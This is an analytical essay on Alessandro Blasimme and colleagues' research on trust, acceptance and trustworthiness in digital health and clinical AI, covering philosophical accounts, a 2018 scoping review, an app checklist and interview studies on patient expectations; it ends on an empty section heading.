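# Alessandro Blasimme on trust and trustworthiness in digital health and clinical AI

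## Blasimme's work and the difference between trust, acceptance and trustworthiness

Alessandro Blasimme is a bioethicist at ETH Zurich who studies the ethics and governance of new medical technology. Much of this work, nearly all of it done with colleagues, is about what leads patients and clinicians to trust health care software, and what the people who build and run the software owe them. These are separate questions because many patients may use a system even if it is bad. Blasimme and his colleagues therefore ask throughout when people's acceptance of a system shows that it deserves their trust.

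Blasimme's *Curriculum Vitae ac Studiorum* (2023) lists a philosophy degree from La Sapienza University of Rome, with a thesis on moral disagreement in democracies, then a master's in bioethics and, in 2012, a doctorate from Milan on the governance of stem cell research. After research posts in Toulouse and Zurich, he took a permanent post as senior scientist at ETH Zurich in 2019. *Alessandro Blasimme*, SNF Nostos' participant page for a 2026 event, places him in ETH Zurich's Health Ethics and Policy Lab and lists his fields as big data, AI, regenerative medicine and precision medicine (treatment fitted to the individual patient).

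### The terms

Digital health has no agreed definition, but it is roughly the use of information technology in health care, including AI. *Elements of Trust in Digital Health Systems* (Adjekum, Blasimme and Vayena, 2018), a review of 278 studies, uses the US Food and Drug Administration's definition, which includes phone apps, wearable devices, telemedicine, personalised medicine and electronic health records.

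Adjekum and colleagues describe trust as a relation in which a trustor is optimistic that a trustee will do what the trustor hopes for. The trustee often has no enforceable obligation to do so, which leaves the trustor open to deception. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, they name the trustee's reliability, competence (having the skill for the task at hand) and integrity (acting honestly in general) as reasons to trust.

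Their explanation of reliability as having a good reputation is a little odd, because a reputation is what other people think of someone. A surgeon can have an excellent reputation while their complication rate is rising and nobody has counted the complications yet. O'Neill's criteria make most sense as qualities of the trustee, a first list of what makes someone trustworthy. If reliability means reputation, one item on that list instead describes whether other people already trust the trustee.

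The philosopher Nickel, in *Ethics in e-trust and e-trustworthiness* (2011), distinguishes trust, an attitude of the person who trusts, from trustworthiness, a property of the person or thing trusted. A trustworthy person or thing is likely to perform as expected and meets the standard to which people hold it when they trust it. *From Theory to Practice* (2025), a viewpoint on the economics of trust in digital health, describes trustworthiness as a precondition for building trust but no guarantee of it. It is right that trustworthiness doesn't guarantee trust. Calling it a precondition works as advice to hospitals but is false as a description, because swindlers often build trust without being trustworthy.

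That leaves acceptance. Adjekum and colleagues mean by it adoption and use "grounded in or at least co-occurring with trust", which puts some trust into the definition. A nurse who enters every prescription into a system she distrusts, because the hospital allows no other way, would not count as accepting it. To compare the terms it helps to let acceptance mean adoption and use, whatever lies behind them. Trust often does lie behind them: in *Factors Influencing the Acceptability, Acceptance, and Adoption of Conversational Agents*, a 2023 review of health chatbots, it was a factor for patients in 36 of 73 studies. (The other 37 don't show patients using chatbots they distrust. Trust may simply not have come up.)

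### A popular app and a sound one

Suppose two phone apps calculate insulin doses for people with diabetes. The first is free, quick and pleasant, and has a million users. But it doesn't account for kidney function, so it recommends too much insulin to people whose kidneys work poorly. The second gets the doses right, and its developer looks for errors and corrects them. Nobody uses it, because people must enter twenty numbers before they can use it.

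People accept and trust the first app even though it isn't trustworthy. The second app is trustworthy, but people neither accept nor trust it. Trust and acceptance can also occur separately, and neither improves the doses an app calculates. A man who believes what he has read about the first app but has no phone to run it on trusts it without using it. If a hospital requires its nurses to use the same app, a nurse who works out each dose again on paper uses it without trusting it.

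The million users don't find out because they notice ease of use in the first minute, while an excessive dose shows up later, if at all, as a spell of low blood sugar that they may put down to a skipped meal. Nickel cites an early study by Briggs and colleagues, who found that people trusted online advice when the site looked good and was easy to navigate. He points out that this leaves open whether an easily navigated site is more likely to be trustworthy.

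Acceptance can be evidence that a service has a particular quality if users can check for that quality and would leave without it. When a video consultation service keeps dropping calls, patients notice and go elsewhere, so if they stay, that is some evidence that the connection is reliable. It is almost no evidence that the medical advice is good. In medicine, patients often can't check the qualities that matter most.

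### What the makers of a system owe its users

The second app is wasted as it stands, and its developer might reasonably want more people to trust it. Nickel discusses what may and must be done to increase trust in software that takes information from patients and gives them a diagnosis, advice or even treatment with no clinician in between. The dose calculators are software of this kind. On the usual view, the maker of a medical product has to make it work and disclose any known defects. Nickel adds that whoever invites patients to rely on such software in serious matters must also give them sound evidence that it is trustworthy.

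The argument starts from evidentialism, Nickel's term for the view that trust should rest on evidence of trustworthiness. The rival view, pragmatism, admits other reasons, for instance that trusting would be good for the patient's health or help the health system run smoothly. Nickel, following the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, replies that these are reasons of the wrong kind. Whether a patient will survive surgery is a different question from whether it would be good to believe so, and the fact that the belief would please the patient's family bears only on the second. The same objection applies to much of the writing on digital health. Adjekum and colleagues, for example, begin from the premise that digital health needs trust to succeed. That may well be true, and it is a reason to want patients to trust an app, but it gives patients no reason to think that the doses are right.

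Nickel then argues that deciding well requires access to the relevant reasons. If Al has to decide about surgery for Betty, who is unconscious, and he flips a coin, he hasn't decided well even if he happens to choose correctly. If he had no way to learn the risks or Betty's wishes, he couldn't have decided well at all. Anyone who could have given him that information but didn't has kept him from deciding well. Makers of medical software can likewise keep patients from deciding well by not giving them the information they need.

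Nickel grants that most manufacturers, such as the makers of fruit juicers, have at most a weak duty to inform people, because doing so takes time and money. Health care is different because its professionals have a duty to help patients as well as to avoid harming them, and Nickel extends this duty to the makers of the software. The argument depends heavily on this extension, even though software firms, unlike doctors, have not joined a profession that carries the duty. Still, a firm that offers to do part of a doctor's job has weak grounds for refusing to take on part of the doctor's obligations.

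People who are ill and tired are also poor judges of error rates, so Nickel counts other things as evidence. A hospital that puts its name on a system stakes its reputation on it, as the VU Medical Center in the Netherlands did with a depression test. Legal penalties for defective systems help, and so does the setting, since a patient who uses the software inside a clinic already has grounds for confidence in the clinic. All of this evidence has limits. An app's own page about its reliability is only as reliable as the app, and fraudsters can copy a logo. A certificate for a depression test in general may not hold for a teenager who takes it, so Nickel wants those who deploy a system to track how it performs in different settings and to answer users' concerns.

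### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Nickel assumes in this paper that people can trust technology, and defends the assumption elsewhere. Hatherley (2020) denies it in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, arguing that people can rely on an AI system, and the system can be reliable, but nobody can properly be said to trust it.

The argument for this starts with two examples of reliance. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave home at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month, and he relies on her to do the same next Monday so that he can rob the house. Brendan, who is chronically ill, relies on Dr. Smith, who has supported him for fifteen years, to do something about his pain. Brendan trusts Dr. Smith, but it would be strange to say that Stan trusts Jane, even though Stan may be just as confident in his prediction.

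Hatherley reviews the main philosophical accounts of what Brendan has and Stan lacks. Some accounts base trust on motive. For the political theorist Russell Hardin, to trust people is to believe that they take one's interests into account *because* they are one's interests. For Annette Baier and Karen Jones, it is to count on their good will. Other accounts base trust on obligation, so that relying on someone means predicting what they will do, while trusting them means judging that they ought to do it. Hatherley argues that AI fits neither kind of account. It has no motives, and if it misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, blaming the software makes no sense, so people look to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley compares confidence in an AI system to confidence that the sun will rise in the east, and would therefore speak of "reliable AI" rather than "trustworthy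 AI", which a European Union expert group had made its goal.

The distinction matters in practice. If AI remained a tool like the stethoscope, patients would keep trusting the doctor who interprets its output, and little would change. But if AI comes to outperform doctors at diagnosis, Hatherley argues, doctors will have an obligation to defer to it. Patients would then in effect be relying on the machine, and their relationship with the doctor would involve less trust. This last inference seems hasty. A doctor who defers to a more accurate AI still has to recognize the cases it can't handle reliably and answer to the patient for the decision, and patients can trust a doctor to do both.

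Hatherley also limits the argument, in a footnote, to trust between persons, setting aside trust in institutions. That is a large omission for medical software. The people whom Hatherley would blame for the missed diagnosis have motives and obligations, so patients can trust them, and can trust the hospital too on any account that allows for trust in organisations. Nickel defines the thing that people trust as a system of "computers, networks and operators", which already includes human beings. Much of the disagreement is about what the trusted thing includes. The remaining question is whether one can hold a device alone to a standard, and ordinary usage seems to support Nickel. People say that a pacemaker ought to keep time without meaning that it is to blame when it stops.

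Adjekum and colleagues leave open whether it is right to speak of trust between people and objects. They report a sociological view that people's readiness to buy or use the products of expertise they can't inspect is a tangible part of trust, which again brings acceptance and trust very close together. But they add that institutional trust and technical reliability are "deeply intertwined" in medical technology. Sanchez, Russo and Conover (2025) go further, arguing that trust and trustworthiness belong to a network in which human agents still play a fundamental role, not to the artefact alone. The chatbot review likewise separates patients' trust in the provider from their trust in the technology, and finds trust in the provider critical to whether patients adopted a chatbot.

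This suggests that we can keep using the word "trustworthy" without settling the philosophical question. Calling the dose calculator trustworthy would mean that its doses are right and that someone competent and honest is responsible for noticing when they stop being right.

### Earned trust in Blasimme's own papers

Among Blasimme's early papers, *Machine learning in medicine* (Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen, 2018), a short article in *PLoS Medicine*, comes closest to saying that trust must be earned. It opens with survey results. In the United Kingdom, 63% of adults were uncomfortable with the use of personal data to improve health care and had an unfavourable view of AI taking over tasks usually done by doctors and nurses. Among German medical students, 83% expected AI to improve medicine, but 56% did not believe that it would make conclusive diagnoses from medical images. About half of the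 decision-makers at American health care organisations expected AI to cause fatal errors.

Vayena and colleagues connect numbers like these to real problems rather than asking how to raise them. They say that machine learning must comply with data protection law, minimise the effects of bias, come under effective regulation and be transparent "to merit the trust of patients and adoption by providers".

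Each condition addresses a particular problem. Privacy law has gaps. In the United States, the main health privacy statute protects patient records but not the readings from a blood glucose app. Bias can enter because the records are wrong about a group, as with the entrenched overdiagnosis of schizophrenia in African Americans, or because they include too few people from it. For example, an algorithm trained mostly on data from older white men makes poor predictions for younger black women. Regulators face software that may change with every use, faster than anyone can run trials on it, so the authors want developers to document the changes and regulators to monitor the product on the market. For transparency, they imagine a device that predicts the genetic mutations in a tumour from images of tissue slides, without its users knowing which image features it relies on. They argue that such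 opacity can make a system less trustworthy, and that developers should explain to doctors at least the general logic of its decisions (how far anyone can explain a particular output is a further problem).

These are conditions for a system to "merit" trust, and none of them concerns how patients feel. A system could meet them all and still be as unpopular as the second dose calculator. The first calculator would fail, probably on regulation, where the article covers safety and efficacy, and perhaps also on bias if its developer had little data from people with kidney disease.

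But Vayena and colleagues never define trust or contrast it with acceptance, and in places they treat the two as the same. They suggest that telling patients about the use of machine learning may increase "their trust and acceptance", as if both would always change together. Adjekum and colleagues blur a different distinction when they offer a questionnaire on patients' trust in telemedicine as a model for tools that would assess trustworthiness. Such a questionnaire measures whether patients trust a tool, so the first dose calculator would score very well on it.

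Neither paper explicitly distinguishes earned trust from mere acceptance, so readers have to infer the distinction from how the work proceeds. Blasimme and Vayena (2020) widened the subject beyond the clinic in *The Ethics of AI in Biomedical Research, Patient Care, and Public Health*, a chapter for an Oxford Handbook. The method later changed as well. The 2018 review collected what people report about their trust, whereas Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, with Blasimme as last author, start from the problems of developing an actual clinical model and ask how to find and measure its bias.

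## The 2018 review of what makes people trust digital health

Adjekum and colleagues studied what patients, health professionals and administrators see as reasons to trust digital health or obstacles to trusting it. They chose a scoping review, which maps a scattered literature rather than answering one narrow question, because researchers use both "digital health" and "trust" in many senses. They identified 24 factors, which are a useful guide to what people care about, but many have little to do with whether a system deserves their trust.

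### From 3,940 search results to 278 studies

The authors searched five databases in July and August 2017 and got 3,940 results. After removing 1,502 duplicates, they screened the remaining 2,438 titles and abstracts. They then read 438 articles in full and kept 278.

Their search terms for trust included "expectation", "confidence" and "experience". A study qualified if it examined people's perceptions, attitudes or expectations of digital health, or pointed to something that might help or hinder trust. So a survey of nurses' experience with a new records system could qualify even if it included no questions about trust.

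The studies come from 40 countries, though 101 are from the United States and 47 from the United Kingdom. Electronic health records and other health IT account for 73 studies each, and wearable devices for only four. Only two are intervention studies, in which researchers change something and observe the effect. The rest may show that people who find a system useful also tend to trust it, but they are much weaker evidence that making a system more useful would increase their trust.

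### How far the two screeners agreed

Adjekum screened all 2,438 titles and abstracts. As a check, Blasimme screened a random 243 of them, and the authors used a statistic called Cohen's kappa to measure how well the two agreed.

Kappa corrects for agreement by luck. Suppose two reviewers each keep one title in ten, at random. Both will reject 81% of the titles (0.9 × 0.9) and both will keep 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on 82% without having read anything. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

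κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 94% of titles, kappa is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Adjekum and Blasimme's agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.661. In a 2012 paper that the review cites, McHugh calls any kappa below 0.60 inadequate, and Adjekum and colleagues describe their figure as "well above" that line. But the figure is an estimate from 243 titles. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the sample, runs from 0.465 to 0.857, so the true agreement could be inadequate by the standard they chose, or very good. McHugh also warns that kappa can understate agreement, and advises researchers to calculate the plain percentage as well. The review doesn't include that percentage, which may well have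 been high.

This kappa measures agreement only on which articles to include. Someone then had to read each results section and decide, for example, whether a doctor's remark about faster referrals belonged under "usefulness" or "improved communication". The review reports no measure of agreement for those decisions, although the whole list depends on them.

### The enablers and impediments

The list has 24 factors. Sixteen are enablers and 10 are impediments, including two that are both. Each count below is the number of studies that support the factor, and "professionals" means health professionals.

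| Type | Factor | Role | Studies | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Usefulness | Enabler | 110 | Patients, professionals |
| Personal | Sociodemographic factors | Both | 84 | Patients, professionals |
| Personal | Limited accessibility | Impediment | 55 | Patients, professionals |
| Personal | Ease of use | Enabler | 30 or 53 | Patients, professionals, administrators |
| Personal | Excessive costs | Impediment | 34 | Patients, professionals, administrators |
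| Personal | Fear of data exploitation | Impediment | 25 | Patients |
| Personal | Fair data access | Enabler | 21 | Patients, professionals |
| Personal | Recommendation by others | Enabler | 17 | Patients, professionals |
| Personal | Self-efficacy | Enabler | 15 | Patients, professionals |
| Personal | Altruism | Enabler | 9 | Patients |
| Technological | Privacy | Enabler | 73 | Patients, professionals |
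| Technological | Defective technology | Impediment | 32 | Patients, professionals, administrators |
| Technological | Customisable design | Enabler | 28 | Patients, professionals |
| Technological | Interoperability | Enabler | 10 | Professionals |
| Institutional | Decreased workloads | Enabler | 82 or 83 | Professionals, administrators |
| Institutional | Provider reputation | Both | 71 | Patients, professionals |
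| Institutional | Stakeholder engagement | Enabler | 71 | Patients, professionals |
| Institutional | Insufficient training | Impediment | 54 | Patients, professionals, administrators |
| Institutional | Poor information quality | Impediment | 51 | Patients, professionals, administrators |
| Institutional | Improved communication | Enabler | 46 | Patients, professionals, administrators |
| Institutional | Inadequate publicity | Impediment | 44 | Patients, professionals, administrators |
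| Institutional | Time-consuming technology | Impediment | 42 | Professionals, administrators |
| Institutional | Initial face-to-face contact | Enabler | 40 | Patients, professionals |
| Institutional | Guidelines for standardised use | Enabler | 22 | Professionals, administrators |

Two rows have two numbers because the review's text and table give different counts. The counts for workloads differ by one study, but for ease of use the text has 53 studies and the table has 30, and the authors don't explain why.

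Provider reputation appears on both sides because a good reputation encourages trust and a bad one discourages it. Most of the list could appear on both sides for the same reason. A system can be easy or hard to use, and "decreased workloads" and "time-consuming technology" are roughly two ends of one scale. So the numbers 16 and 10 depend a good deal on how the authors named the factors.

Sociodemographic factors, such as ethnicity, income and education, are harder to explain. Adjekum and colleagues suggest that people with few resources are more vulnerable if someone breaks their trust, and may therefore be warier. People at the top may trust new technology because they feel able to control it. Or they may expect more of health care and so set a higher bar. Each of these is plausible, but an account on which wealth can either raise or lower trust doesn't predict much. The authors say as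 much in effect, since they call the evidence mixed and ask for more research. (In one study they cite, patients' characteristics other than age rarely predicted trust in a doctor.)

### What the factors have to do with trustworthiness

Sorting the 24 factors by subject helps, though Adjekum and colleagues don't do this. Altruism, self-efficacy (here, skill in managing one's own health) and sociodemographic factors are about the user, so they can't show whether a system is sound. A dose calculator, for example, is no more accurate when its user has a degree.

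Another five factors are impressions that users form or pick up from others: usefulness, recommendations, provider reputation, fear of data exploitation, and what they have or haven't learned from publicity. Impressions can be evidence of trustworthiness if they depend on how well the system performs. For instance, according to the review, poor performance statistics lower people's expectations of a provider, but this requires somebody to collect and publish the statistics.

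Often nobody checks whether a source deserves trust. The review reports, for example, that patients and professionals had trouble judging the quality of health information on the web, so they relied heavily on recommendations from family, colleagues and acquaintances. But a colleague may not have been able to judge the information either, and may have relied on someone else's recommendation. Many people can therefore come to accept a website that none of them has checked.

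The remaining 16 factors concern the system or the organisation that runs it. Nine of these mostly affect whether the system is practical and pleasant to use: ease of use, cost, accessibility, customisable design, interoperability (working together with other software), workload, time, communication and a first meeting in person. The other seven clearly bear on trustworthiness: privacy, fair data access, defects, information quality, guidelines, training and stakeholder engagement. Some cases are debatable, since interoperability, for example, becomes a safety matter when a record of a patient's allergy is lost between two programs. But moving one or two factors across wouldn't change the split much.

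Even these seven come from people's reported priorities, expectations, perceptions and attitudes. The 73 studies under "privacy" therefore show that privacy matters to people, not that any of the systems kept patients' data private.

Some of the review's factors may not concern trust. The authors define acceptance as already including some trust, and they describe high costs as a barrier to trust "and, therefore, acceptance". But a woman who can't afford a glucose monitor may still trust it completely. *Navigation, Adoption, and Use of Digital Health Technologies for Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, a 2026 focus group study, notes that many of the review's factors match the constructs of a model of technology acceptance. One would expect this if the factors are largely reasons for using a technology.

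### Why the counts are not weights

The review lists 110 studies for usefulness and 32 for defective technology. These counts depend heavily on what the researchers asked, so they don't show that people care about usefulness more than three times as much. If researchers asked whether an app was easy to use in ninety studies and whether it ever gave a wrong dose in three, at most three studies could link wrong doses to a loss of trust, even if everyone who got a wrong dose stopped trusting the app.

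How often a factor came up also depends on whom the studies asked. Of the 278 studies, 187 covered patients or the public, 101 covered health professionals and 20 covered administrators. Only professionals, who have to work with several programs at once, raised interoperability, so most of the studies were unlikely to find it. The counts also give a study with a dozen interviews the same weight as a survey of thousands, and they don't go down when a study looks for an effect of ease of use and finds none.

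Adjekum and colleagues present the list as groundwork for metrics that administrators could use to assess digital health services, and they say that each metric would need validation before use. They don't claim that the counts are weights, or that the list already measures trustworthiness. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the list is crude, but it leaves open what to validate the metrics against. If they are validated against patients' trust, the popular dose calculator will pass, so someone would have to compare the scores with the doses it recommends.

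### The app checklist

The review's first author, by then publishing as Afua van Haasteren, later built a tool of roughly this kind, a checklist for developers of health apps, with Vayena and others but not Blasimme. The review and the tool are both chapters of the same thesis, *Trust in Digital Health*.

Van Haasteren, Gille and colleagues (2019), in *Development of the mHealth App Trustworthiness checklist*, began with 15 studies of physical activity apps. They then held four focus groups with 20 users of such apps, aged 20 to 45, recruited through posters on a Swiss university campus. The participants ranked a list of useful features and discussed what made an app trustworthy, and the researchers turned their answers into checklist items. Six technical experts commented on a draft and asked for stronger wording on accuracy and privacy. The final version had 41 items. Because the participants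 were young and mostly healthy, their answers are probably a better guide to activity apps than to medical software in general.

Van Haasteren, Vayena and Powell (2020) tested the checklist in *The Mobile Health App Trustworthiness Checklist* by surveying people with experience of developing apps. Of the 49 who were eligible, 23 finished the survey, fewer than the 30 the researchers wanted. Respondents rated statements such as "The app can provide accurate measurements" on a five-point scale, and an item stayed on the list if more people agreed with it than disagreed.

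Only one item failed, the statement that the app can inform users about errors in its measurements. Ten respondents agreed, eleven disagreed and eight were neutral, so one different answer would have kept it in. Van Haasteren and colleagues call this information vital to users' trust and urge developers to be open about it, but they followed their rule and removed the item. They suggest that it got low ratings because it doesn't apply to every app. That seems a reason to keep it only for apps that take measurements, where a hidden error can hurt people.

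The items about popularity stayed on the list, so developers can still tick a box for showing how often people have downloaded the app, for displaying its positive reviews, or for getting it featured in the app store. Yet the authors cite a study by Plante and colleagues on why an inaccurate blood pressure app was popular. Respondents suggested one better signal, the number of people who uninstall an app, since those people have at least tried it. The authors added that to the list, along with disclosure of the app's business model.

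The checklist has items on accuracy, sound research and outside certification, and a careful developer who worked through them might well find the fault in the dose calculator. But a careless developer would tick "accurate" in good faith, and the survey can't distinguish these cases. The paper describes the checklist as validated, but the respondents rated what an app or a company *can* do, so their answers show that a few dozen people in the trade thought most items were feasible. Validating the checklist in the sense that matters here would mean testing whether apps that meet it give patients correct information more often than apps that don't.

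The checklist's purpose is also somewhat unclear. Università della Svizzera italiana's *Digital awareness* (2022), an interview with Marta Fadda, who helped develop the checklist, presents it as a tool for users to judge apps. The interview also includes advice that developers must signal their honesty and competence to be perceived as trustworthy. Honest developers do need to do this, or nobody will find them, but a list of what makes users trust an app helps dishonest developers just as much.

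### Measuring trust apart from use

*A systematic review of consumers' and healthcare professionals' trust in digital healthcare* (2025), by Soraia de Camargo Catapan, Jaimon Kelly and colleagues at the University of Queensland, had a narrower criterion than the 2018 review and included only studies that measured trust. It covered 49 studies published between 2010 and 2023. The researchers treated trust and use separately, so they could examine how the two are related, which the 2018 review could not easily do. People who trusted digital health care more also tended to be more willing to use it.

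They were less happy with how the studies measured trust. According to *Unveiling Trust in Digital Healthcare*, the team's own summary, over 40% of the studies gave no clear definition of trust. Many used questionnaires that didn't fit the service being studied. A questionnaire about a monitor that patients wear at home, for example, should ask whether they think its readings are accurate. Similarly, *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review of 40 articles, found that only 15 defined trust and that no two used the same definition.

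Many of the factors in the Queensland review, such as privacy concerns, data accuracy, education, income and human contact, also appear in the 2018 review. This makes it more likely that they affect trust. It doesn't help establish whether that trust is well placed, because both reviews rely on people's own reports.

Catapan and colleagues found that professionals trust a technology more after education about it and after seeing it perform well, while patients' trust in their providers can extend to the digital services those providers endorse. *Impact of Digital Health on Patient-Provider Relationships in Respiratory Secondary Care*, a 2025 systematic review, reports much the same pattern in lung clinics, where clinicians relied mainly on evidence and patients on their clinicians. A patient's trust in a home lung monitor can therefore be second-hand evidence that the monitor works, provided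 that the clinician who recommended it has seen how it performs and not just read the brochure.

Felix Gille, who also worked on the app checklist, and three co-authors point out in *From Theory to Practice* that people may use a service without trusting it because they have no other choice or think little is at stake. When several services seem equally trustworthy, people will probably choose by price or convenience. Catapan therefore went too far in telling Attwooll (2025), in the news report *Trust in digital healthcare 'poorly measured'*, that people who don't trust digital health care won't use it.

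Gille and his co-authors are mainly interested in what it costs to build trust. Guidelines for trustworthy digital health recommend many measures, from encryption to public consultation, but rarely help anyone choose among them. At a workshop in Bern, the only IT security employee of a small firm asked which of the listed principles were cost-effective. The authors think nobody has the evidence to answer. They propose "trust performance indicators" so that organisations can compare what they spend with the trust they gain. These could include surveys before and after a measure is introduced, interviews with users, and data that services already collect.

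This would be useful to the person in Bern, but much depends on what the indicators count. Suppose the maker of the popular dose calculator has two options. A redesign costs 10,000 francs and raises users' trust by ten points. A trial in patients with kidney disease costs 500,000 francs and leads to the fault being found and fixed, but it doesn't raise trust, because users never knew about the fault. If the maker counts only trust gained per franc, it will choose the redesign, and more people will take too much insulin. Gille and his co-authors would hardly want this. They want continual checks on safety and effectiveness, and they warn against "trust washing", in which organisations advertise trust without doing the work behind it. The evaluation therefore has to include the dosing errors that each option prevents and count extra trust in a faulty calculator as a harm.

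## What patients and clinicians expect of clinical AI, and what institutions owe them

The factors in the 2018 review help explain what encourages people to trust a system, but reveal little about what people want it to do or who should answer for its mistakes. Amann, Vayena and colleagues (2023) asked stroke survivors, their relatives and health professionals about these questions in *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*. Blasimme is the last author, and he and Amann grouped the coded interview passages into themes. They and their co-authors write that the study goes beyond "mere technology acceptance or rejection". This broader focus was more or less necessary, because none of the participants mentioned any direct experience with medical AI.

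Amann and colleagues analysed interviews with 34 people, held in Germany and Switzerland between September 2019 and February 2020: 14 professionals (half of them physicians), 14 stroke survivors and 6 relatives. The interviewers asked about stroke care and what participants thought AI was. They then described a fictional patient whose doctors use an AI-based clinical decision support system, and asked what participants expected of it. They didn't correct misunderstandings, so the answers also show how differently people imagine AI.

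### Four roles for AI

Amann and colleagues found four roles in the answers. The table gives the number of people who described each one.

| Role | What the AI does | Professionals (of 14) | Survivors (of 14) | Relatives (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Collects patient data and passes it on | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Assistive | Offers options for the clinician to weigh | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Advisory | Makes a recommendation that stands unless the clinician rejects it | 11 | 7 | 0 |
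| Autonomous | Decides by itself, and the clinician can't easily step in | 9 | 8 | 4 |

Survivors and relatives described autonomous AI more often than any other kind, usually with robots in mind. This does not mean they wanted it, and few participants thought it realistic in the near future.

Participants warned that clinicians might be slower to challenge a model that advises them than one that only assists them. Suppose a model predicts how a stroke patient will do with and without a clot-dissolving drug. As an assistant, it shows the doctor both predictions, but as an adviser it recommends the drug, and a tired doctor on a night shift who disagrees has to overrule it. The model is equally accurate in both roles, but a hospital that uses it as an adviser needs better safeguards. Amann and colleagues therefore want questions of liability and explainability worked out separately for each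 kind of use.

Surveys that ask people whether they trust medical AI can also mislead, because respondents may have different roles among the four in mind. One person may say yes thinking of paperwork, while another may say no thinking of a robot surgeon.

### Human contact and responsibility

Most participants liked the idea of medical AI and expected it to make decisions faster and more accurate. Some hoped it would also be fairer, because a patient's age or looks can sway a doctor. But many doubted it would help with what troubled them most. Survivors talked about disputes with insurers, getting dressed and going back to work. One professional said the usual problem is too little physiotherapy after discharge, not a poor choice of treatment. A relative was tired of filling in the same questionnaire at every new practice, a problem that calls for shared records more than AI.

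Most participants were convinced that AI couldn't replace people in health care. One survivor recalled that talking to someone during a bad period had helped with both mood and speech. Another, who volunteers with patients, expected hospitals to use any time saved by AI to cut staff. Hospital managers decide what happens to that time, so no test of the software could settle this worry, and a patient could reasonably trust the software while distrusting the managers.

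Participants widely agreed that the clinician or care team is responsible for medical decisions, and most wanted a human to be able to intervene. But one professional described relying on software that monitors patients for irregular heart rhythms. This person had no way to check its output and would still have to take the blame for an error. In such a case, the clinician's responsibility does little to protect patients.

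Amann and colleagues discuss the view, which Hatherley shares, that doctors would have to defer to a system that outperforms them. They think clinicians are unlikely to hand over decisions while they remain morally and legally responsible. But the professional with the heart monitor had already handed over a narrow decision, and knew of no case in which the software had missed anything. Other participants feared this would happen on a larger scale, with clinicians trusting a system blindly, a form of automation bias, and the next generation losing the skill to work without it. One said that doctors already order scans when they are sure of the diagnosis, because they don't trust themselves.

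The study uses the sociology of expectations, a framework in which people's beliefs about what a technology will do help to shape what it becomes. The expectations it reports include demands as well as predictions. Participants predicted that doctors would stop checking, but their expectation that doctors would stay responsible was mostly a demand. The demands are more useful for judging whether a system deserves trust, because one can find out whether a hospital's doctors are able to overrule the system and have the time and information to do it sensibly.

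### Whether to tell patients

Participants disagreed about whether doctors should tell patients that AI has guided their care. One professional compared doing so to explaining a drug's side effects, and thought patients should hear roughly what data a prediction is based on and how reliable the prediction is. A relative wanted explicit consent that patients could withdraw, as with organ donation. A survivor objected that nobody asks patients which books their doctor may read. Some participants feared that the information would overwhelm patients, especially in an emergency, or erode their trust.

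Fear of eroding trust is a poor reason for not telling patients. If they would trust a system less once they knew its error rate, their present trust depends on not knowing it. The argument about emergencies is stronger, since someone having a stroke can't weigh error rates, though the hospital can still explain afterwards. The comparison with books works for a tool whose output the doctor can judge, but much less well for the heart monitor.

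These views come from 34 people whom the researchers found through their own contacts, medical and patient associations, and referrals. Amann and colleagues note that such people may be unusually comfortable with technology, and that interviewers raised some ethical issues when participants didn't. They also note that the interviews ended just before the Covid-19 pandemic, which made medical ethics a public topic. Chatbots became common well after the interviews, so many patients today will have used AI themselves.

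More recent research finds similar demands. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* reports a survey of 313 patients in an urban American health system between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these patients, 92% stressed transparency as a condition of trust, and 82% stressed oversight by clinicians. Clinicians are still divided about disclosure. In *From resistance to reliance*, an interview study, 10 of 18 radiologists said that patients should be informed and able to consent, while 5 saw no need as long as a radiologist reviews the result.

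Practice may fall short of these demands. Fewer than half of the 313 patients knew that doctors use AI in medical decisions. In *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support*, three ophthalmologists who had worked with such a system said that it ran in the background and that their patients were unaware of it. Those patients can't have accepted or rejected the system, so their continued visits to the clinic are not evidence of whether they accept it.

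### Insurers and research data

Patients also provide the data from which researchers build these systems, and they can refuse to. Blasimme, Vayena and Van Hoyweghen (2019) argue in *Big Data, precision medicine and private insurance* that private insurers could give them a reason to refuse. Their example is national precision medicine projects, which pool genetic and other health data from very large numbers of people. If insurers could claim access to the data, or to health information derived from it, people would be less willing to enrol, which would make the data less useful to science.

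Suppose a woman whose mother died young of heart disease is invited to join such a project. She would like to help, but she also wants life insurance, and a genetic result on file might raise her premium. Declining is sensible for her but bad for the research, because the people with the most to fear from insurers probably often have the most informative data.

Blasimme and his co-authors answer with the principles of trustworthiness, openness and evidence. In the woman's case, these would most naturally require the project to keep its promises about who may use her data, insurers and researchers to be open about any access insurers have, and insurers to show that a kind of data predicts risk before they use it to set prices. A reassuring leaflet might also persuade her to enrol, but it would not protect her.

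The argument depends on a prediction about behaviour, and the evidence for it is thin. *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Perceived Barriers to Genetics and Precision Medicine* studied rural participants in an American university's biobank (a store of samples and health data for research). They worried about discrimination by insurers but rarely rejected genomic research because of it. This is a weak test, since the study didn't include people whom that worry had kept out of the biobank. The worry is partly justified, because a federal law forbids genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment but doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

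The opposite danger is that people enrol and insurers later benefit from their data. According to The Observer's *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms*, UK Biobank, which holds samples and records from about 500,000 volunteers, opened its database to companies in the insurance sector several times between 2020 and 2023. The companies wanted to build tools that help insurers predict a person's risk of chronic disease. Such a tool needn't reveal anything about a particular volunteer, but some volunteers might well not have wanted to help build it. They had joined years before, so their willingness to enrol is no evidence of whether these later decisions were good.

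### Involving the people affected

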